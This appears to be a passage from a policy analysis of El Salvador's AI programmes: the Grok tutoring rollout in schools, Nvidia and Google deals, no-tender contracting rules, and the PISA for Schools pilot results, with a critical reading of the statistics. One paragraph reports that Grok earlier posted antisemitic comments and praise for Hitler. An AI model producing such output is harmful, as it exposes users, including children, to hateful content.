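On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy its chatbot, Grok, in more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years. More than one million students would get tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adjusts to their pace, with thousands of teachers as "collaborative partners in education". The company called this the world's first nationwide AI education programme. On that schedule, the deployment would finish in December 2027 and should now be about halfway through.

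The announcement doesn't give a price or say who pays. If the government pays, parents and taxpayers would want to compare the cost with the cost of hiring more teachers. If Grok is free, xAI still gains a great deal, including a project to show other governments, which it invites to get in touch in the same announcement. A free trial would also leave the education ministry in a weak position to bargain once a million children were used to the product.

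The most obvious objection is Grok's record. Earlier in 2025, the chatbot produced posts that appeared to include antisemitic comments and praise for Adolf Hitler, according to Newsday's report on the agreement. xAI said that it was taking the posts down, and Musk said that Grok was improving. The episode shows that xAI released a product whose checks failed badly, though it doesn't prove that Grok will produce such things in a classroom, because models change quickly and a school version could have stricter filters than the public one. People noticed those posts because they were public, whereas a vile or wrong answer to a ten-year-old in a private tutoring session could easily go unreported.

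xAI's announcement mentions safety, but only in general terms. The company and the government are to develop "methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for responsible AI use in classrooms, with attention to local contexts and "human-centered impact". That makes the safety framework something the project will produce, when parents would reasonably expect it before the first lesson. The announcement has no minimum age, no account of what teachers can see and no procedure for reporting a harmful answer. Bukele, in the same document, calls the country "a testbed for innovation". He meant it as praise, but the people on the testbed are children, and most of them have no other school to go to.

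The announcement also does not specify what "datasets" means, who will own them, or whether xAI may train future models on them. They could be mathematics exercises in Salvadoran Spanish, which would be harmless and useful, or records of what a million children typed to a chatbot, including their mistakes and perhaps their troubles at home. Salvadoran data protection law would not necessarily require the ministry to ask parents for consent, because public interest is a lawful ground for processing personal data without it.

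ANIA's rules wouldn't help much either. They require registration for some educational uses of AI, but not for a tutor that only picks a pupil's next exercise, even though it could hold a child back for months by setting exercises that are too easy.

There is a reasonable case for trying AI in schools, since a teacher with forty pupils can't adjust each lesson to each child and a chatbot might be able to. Newsday cited a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation poll of more than 2,000 American public school teachers, in which six in ten had used AI for work over the past school year. Of those, about eight in ten found that it saved them time. But the questions covered tasks such as making worksheets and quizzes, so the poll is much better evidence for giving Grok to Salvadoran teachers than to their pupils. Critics worry that students who rely on AI will learn less about thinking for themselves.

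### Nvidia and ARK

There is less evidence for two smaller initiatives. One is a national AI laboratory, which would train Salvadorans and work on projects such as forecasting landslides and floods. The National Bitcoin Office announced a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia to create it on 21 April 2025, according to CriptoTendencias, a cryptocurrency news site. A letter of intent usually records that two parties hope to make a deal and seldom obliges either to spend anything. CriptoTendencias also praises the plan for avoiding total dependence on outside suppliers, but the laboratory would run on Nvidia's platforms.

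According to the same article, a pilot called ARK Educate AI and Robotics reached 20 schools and more than 19,000 students. The student figure is hard to interpret without confirmation from the schools or the education ministry, because "reaching" a student could mean a year of robotics lessons or a single demonstration.

### National projects without a tender

In September 2026 the assembly extended special purchasing rules to AI projects in general. Hayem submitted the bill on the president's behalf, as she had the AI promotion law. *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026) reports that the decree covers projects in AI, robotics and similar technologies that ANIA promotes or coordinates. These can include research, AI software and data centres. ANIA decides by resolution which projects count as national projects.

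The decree declares these projects a priority and of public utility. Under certain conditions, it allows direct contracting, in which the state chooses a supplier without a competitive tender. It also simplifies some paperwork, regulates the hiring of foreign specialists, and covers projects with outside funding. Projects already under way can join if they meet the decree's requirements.

Decree 840 created an exception for one named company, but the 2026 decree could create one for any company. ANIA, which already promotes AI and monitors compliance with the AI law, now also chooses which projects may qualify for easier access to public contracts. The AI law also lets ANIA take donations, even from companies it supervises. The agency's director had just resigned for another post at the start of July, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia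 Artificial* (2026).

Governments sometimes have good reasons to buy directly. A tender can take many months, and an AI model may be out of date by the end of it. Sometimes only one company sells what the state needs. But these reasons apply mainly to the first purchase, and the decree's priority status also covers operation, maintenance, updates and expansion. That work can go on for many years, during which a supplier that faces no competition can raise its prices because switching to another has become expensive.

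Much depends on how strict the conditions for direct contracting are and whether anyone outside the executive can enforce them. Requiring ANIA to publish each resolution, with its reasons, the supplier's name and the price, would let journalists and competitors spot a bad deal, whereas requiring only an internal justification would achieve very little. Existing projects are also included, so DoctorSV and the Grok programme might qualify, though this doesn't mean that ANIA has designated either of them.

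### Dependence on suppliers and access to citizens' data

A joint announcement is good evidence that both sides agreed to something, since Google or xAI would surely object if Bukele invented a partnership. But it is weak evidence that they delivered what they promised. Neither a president nor a company benefits from publicizing delays, so someone who reads only announcements will learn about every launch and almost no failures.

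The agreements will probably make El Salvador dependent on a few American companies. Google already supplies the state's email and documents and the main learning platform of its schools, and under the 2023 agreement it would also run the systems for invoices, permits and educational data. Each of these would be difficult to move. Decree 840 lets agencies keep using Google's services after the seven years end, which is sensible because it prevents services such as hospital records from going offline when the contract ends. But as long as the contract stays secret, a rival that wants to bid in 2030 won't know what price it has to beat.

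A small country can't build its own cloud or frontier model, so some dependence is unavoidable. Costa Rica and Estonia also buy from big American companies. A government can still insist on formats that other suppliers can read, the right to take its data away, and a fixed renewal price. The Google contract may contain all of these terms. If it does, the government could answer its critics by publishing them, without harming itself.

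Supporters of Google Distributed Cloud stress that it stores data locally. This can help with legal requirements and slow connections, but wherever the server is, who can read the data depends on who holds the encryption keys and administrator accounts, and on what the contract lets the company do with the data.

Many Salvadorans may worry less about the company than about their own government. Health records, school records, permits and invoices used to be kept in separate offices, often on paper. Once they are digital and on shared systems, one government agency can far more easily look up another's records. Because the data protection law exempts police work, a patient could not use it to find out whether the police had consulted her medical file. There is no evidence that the police have consulted medical files through DoctorSV or any Google system. But the government probably used Pegasus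 spyware against reporters, so a technical barrier between clinics and the police would protect patients better than a promise.

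## What school tests and international rankings show

### How the AI tutor programme works

Officials have reported international test results for only one of the government's AI projects, the school programme. It began with ten schools in 2024 and aims to reach about 500,000 students, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). It then ran in 171 public schools for just over a year, and by September 2026 more than 1,000 had joined. Bukele has promised to reach every public school within 18 months, by about March 2028. xAI counted more than 5,000 public schools, so the education ministry would have to add over 200 a month to meet that deadline.

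Pupils use the AI tutor, a digital platform, alongside ordinary lessons. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) describes how it can set exercises, answer questions, repeat explanations and adjust the difficulty. Pupils can get another explanation without waiting for the teacher, or new work if they finish early.

Besides the AI tutor, the pilot schools got teacher training, support for administrators, new materials, monitoring, and better infrastructure and internet connections, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*. The article lists three suppliers of the AI tools: xAI, which provided Grok, and two education companies, Kira Learning from the United States and I Hate Flying Bugs from South Korea.

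Grok can have had only a small effect on the results so far. xAI announced its agreement about six months before the test, and the Salvadoran school year starts around the beginning of February. Pupils therefore had at most about five months of lessons with Grok, unless they were using it before the announcement.

### The June 2026 test

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, uses a sample that represents a whole country. PISA for Schools covers the same subjects on a comparable scale, but it is meant to help individual schools find their strengths and weaknesses, and its results cannot be extrapolated to the country (Alas, 2026, *PISA vs. PISA for Schools*).

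In June 2026, 1,198 pupils in the 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools. Bukele announced that they had beaten the national average in reading, mathematics and science, and that their results were comparable to the German and Swedish averages in PISA 2022. According to Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026), the World Bank made the same comparison on social media and called the results surprising and very encouraging, but noted that they did not describe the whole school system.

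Tanja Vujicic, who manages PISA for Schools at the OECD, presented the results in San Salvador on 8 September. She said she was one of the few people in her position with good news to bring, and praised the pupils' adaptability and their teachers' support, according to Diario La Página's *PISA for Schools destaca resultados excepcionales de 171 centros educativos salvadoreños* (2026). She also worried that family support was declining.

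Officials publicized the comparison with Germany and Sweden rather than the pilot's scores, but the size of the claim can be estimated. Both countries scored slightly above the 2022 OECD average, which Tes, a British education magazine, gives as 472 in mathematics, 476 in reading and 485 in science. El Salvador's national averages in PISA 2025 were 346, 366 and 385, according to *¿Cómo le fue a la región?*, an Inter-American Development Bank note by Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues based on the OECD's tables. For the comparison to hold, the pilot pupils must have scored at least 126 points above the national average in mathematics, 110 in reading and 100 in science.

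The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that 100 points equalled one standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, so the gap is 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations. The OECD also estimates that pupils gain about 20 points a year, which would put the pilot pupils five or six years ahead of the average Salvadoran of their age.

A programme about a year old is very unlikely to have produced the whole gap, since experiments in education seldom produce gains of even a third of a standard deviation. Most of the gap almost certainly comes from differences that existed before the programme started, or from who took the test.

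### Who took the test

Bukele says the government chose the 171 schools because they had adequate infrastructure and connectivity, and communities willing to try the new model. El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* also lists teacher readiness. Schools with good internet and keen teachers were probably already doing better than average.

But the choice of schools probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues report in *¿Cuántos tienen bajo desempeño?* that 42 percent of the most advantaged quarter of Salvadoran pupils fell below the basic level in science in PISA 2025. That level starts at about 410 points, so even a typical pupil from a well-off family scored far below the German average, and a pilot made up entirely of schools in comfortable neighbourhoods would still have had a large gap to close.

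The choice of pupils could matter more. The test covered about seven per school, whereas national PISA normally tests about 42. PISA for Schools usually tests several dozen because it is meant to give each school its own result. With seven pupils, a school's average could easily be off by 50 points, or two and a half years of learning. The average for all 171 schools is much more reliable because such errors largely cancel out, but only if the pupils were chosen at random.

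*Alumnos salvadoreños destacan en prueba PISA aplicada a 171 escuelas* (Rodas, 2026) calls the pupils volunteers, which may mean only that nobody had to sit the test. But if a school with thirty 15-year-olds sent its best seven, they would score perhaps 90 points above their own school's average. That would account for most of the gap without any effect from the tutor. There is no evidence that schools did this, and the OECD usually draws names at random. Some schools may also have had only seven pupils of the right age. The government could settle the matter by publishing how it chose the 1,198 pupils, along with their scores.

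### What caused the results

Even if the sampling was sound, measuring the programme's effect would require these schools' scores from before it began, or the June 2026 scores of similar schools without it. Nobody has reported either set of scores.

Even such a comparison would not isolate the AI tutor's effect, because the schools got so much else at the same time. A better-trained teacher with a working internet connection might have raised scores without the tutor. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, from the OECD, describes the link between AI use and performance as complex, depending on how students use AI and what for.

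Bukele concedes most of this. Two days after announcing the results, he replied to critics in a series of posts, which *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) summarizes. He wrote that the government had never presented the results as a national average, that the 171 schools were not a representative sample, and that AI tutors alone could not explain the improvement. His description of the results is more careful than many of the headlines, including those on sites friendly to him.

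He also acknowledged a selection effect, but argued that the government could reproduce the same conditions elsewhere by installing connectivity, improving buildings, training teachers and providing the same technology, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). This is a fair answer for connectivity and buildings, but the government can't make head teachers enthusiastic, and the schools that join last will probably include many that never wanted to take part.

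The expansion offers a cheap way to measure the tutor's effect. The ministry can't add 4,000 schools at once, so it could choose the first ones by lottery and, after a year, test students both there and at the schools still waiting. It would have to do so soon. Periódico Equilibrium's *Todas las escuelas del país participarán en programa PISA en 2028* (2026) reports that every school will take part in PISA in 2028. That would remove the problem of choosing schools, but if Bukele keeps his promise, every school will have the tutor by then, and there will be none without it for comparison.

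### The national PISA results

The OECD published the national PISA 2025 results on 8 September, the same day as the event in San Salvador.

| | El Salvador 2025 | Change since 2022 | Latin America 2025 | OECD 2025 | Salvadorans below basic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 385 | +12 | 399 | 482 | 65% |
| Reading | 366 | +2 | 389 | 461 | 71% |
| Mathematics | 346 | +3 | 370 | 463 | 88% |

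El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* gives the changes since 2022 but swaps two scores, listing 385 for mathematics and 346 for science. The OECD figures are 346 for mathematics and 385 for science. Centroamérica360's *Guatemala y El Salvador con los niveles más bajo en conocimiento* reported at the time that the 2022 mathematics score was 343, which also fits a three-point rise to 346.

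Nearly nine in ten Salvadoran 15-year-olds in the PISA population lack basic mathematics. The country also scored 401 in a new test of computational problem solving, below the Latin American average of 418 and the OECD average of 500. These results are awkward for a government that wants to build an AI industry, although today's 15-year-olds did most of their schooling before the AI programme existed.

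The 12-point gain in science is real, though, and amounts to a little over half a year of learning. The OECD's *Executive summary* lists El Salvador among the countries where science scores have risen since 2022. The changes in reading and mathematics are too small to distinguish confidently from chance, so officials who advertise gains in all three subjects are overstating them. But even an unchanged reading score compares well with the OECD average, which fell by 15 points over the same three years.

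El Salvador has taken part in PISA only twice, so it is too early to call this a trend. *¿Cuánto mejoró la región?*, by Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues, leaves the country out of its long-term comparisons, which require at least three comparable rounds.

Education minister Karla Trigueros credited the country's progress partly to wider access to digital devices and the use of AI. Devices may have helped, but the AI pilot can't have done much, because it covered only about 3 percent of public schools in 2025. Even if it had raised every pupil's score in those schools by an implausible 100 points, the national average would have risen by about three. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* also cautions that PISA results reflect everything pupils have learned up to the age of 15, rather than the effect of one particular policy.

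Some critics have also overstated their case. *Qué consideraciones debemos estimar de los resultados de la prueba PISA* (2026), by the educator Luis Arnoldo Colato Hernández in Diario Co Latino, called the results disastrous and put El Salvador third from last among 91 countries. He is right that the scores are terrible, but the ranking is wrong. Guatemala, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic all scored lower in every subject, so El Salvador was fourth from last at worst.

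In *Economía e IA* (Diario Co Latino, 2026), Leonel Herrera criticizes Bukele for talking about AI tutors instead of hunger. He cites a consumer foundation's study which found that 41.7 percent of Salvadorans have trouble affording food. That is a good reason to check whether the tutor is worth its cost, since a school meal may well do more for a hungry child's mathematics. It isn't much of an argument against improving schools, because better schools are one of the few lasting ways out of poverty.

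### The World Bank loan

According to a subheading in Minero's article, the pilot's results prompted international funding for the expansion, but the test results cannot have prompted the main loan. The World Bank (2026) approved AprendES, a programme with a $501 million loan for Salvadoran public schools, on 31 March 2026, more than two months before the test. The bank may have seen earlier data from the pilot, and the test results may yet attract more money.

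AprendES supports a government programme that runs from 2026 to 2031 and covers grades 2 to 11. It pays for structured lessons with digital resources, remedial teaching in reading and mathematics, and a bigger role for school principals in coaching teachers. It also funds student assessments, better information systems, connectivity and working devices. AI is one of several tools mentioned in the announcement.

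The World Bank releases the loan as the government achieves agreed results, which include progress in learning and effective use of technology. This is a sensible way to lend, because El Salvador can't collect the full amount just by buying tablets. It also gives officials a financial reason to want good test scores, so it matters a lot who chooses the pupils to be tested and who marks the tests.

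The loan also affects how much weight the World Bank's praise deserves. By September the bank had already committed half a billion dollars to modernizing these schools, so success would reflect well on it. Success would also reflect well on the development bank CAF, which supports the reform. Its education director, Miriam Preckler, said the pilot pupils had done better than Germany in some areas. The World Bank did at least publish its warning about the 171 schools together with its praise.

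### GIRAI and ILIA

Two international indices score countries on AI itself. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), published in 2024, covers 138 countries. Its researchers looked for evidence on 19 topics, such as data protection, children's rights and public procurement. For each topic, they gave separate scores for government frameworks (laws and policies), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society.

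El Salvador's result in that edition is based on evidence collected from November 2021 to November 2023, before the AI promotion law, ANIA, the data protection law and the xAI agreement, so it is no basis for judging any of them. The Google partnership of August 2023 falls just inside the period.

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) comes from Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and the UN's economic commission for the region. Its three parts cover infrastructure, data and skilled people; research and adoption; and governance, including national strategies, institutions and regulation. The first edition, in 2023, left El Salvador out. The 2024 edition included it but came out before the law, so only later editions could take the law into account.

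A country can raise its governance score in an index like this by passing a law and creating an agency, and El Salvador has done both. GIRAI's category for government actions comes closer to measuring what happens afterwards, but a government can earn points in it by running training or publishing guidance. Neither index is designed to measure whether ANIA enforces the law.
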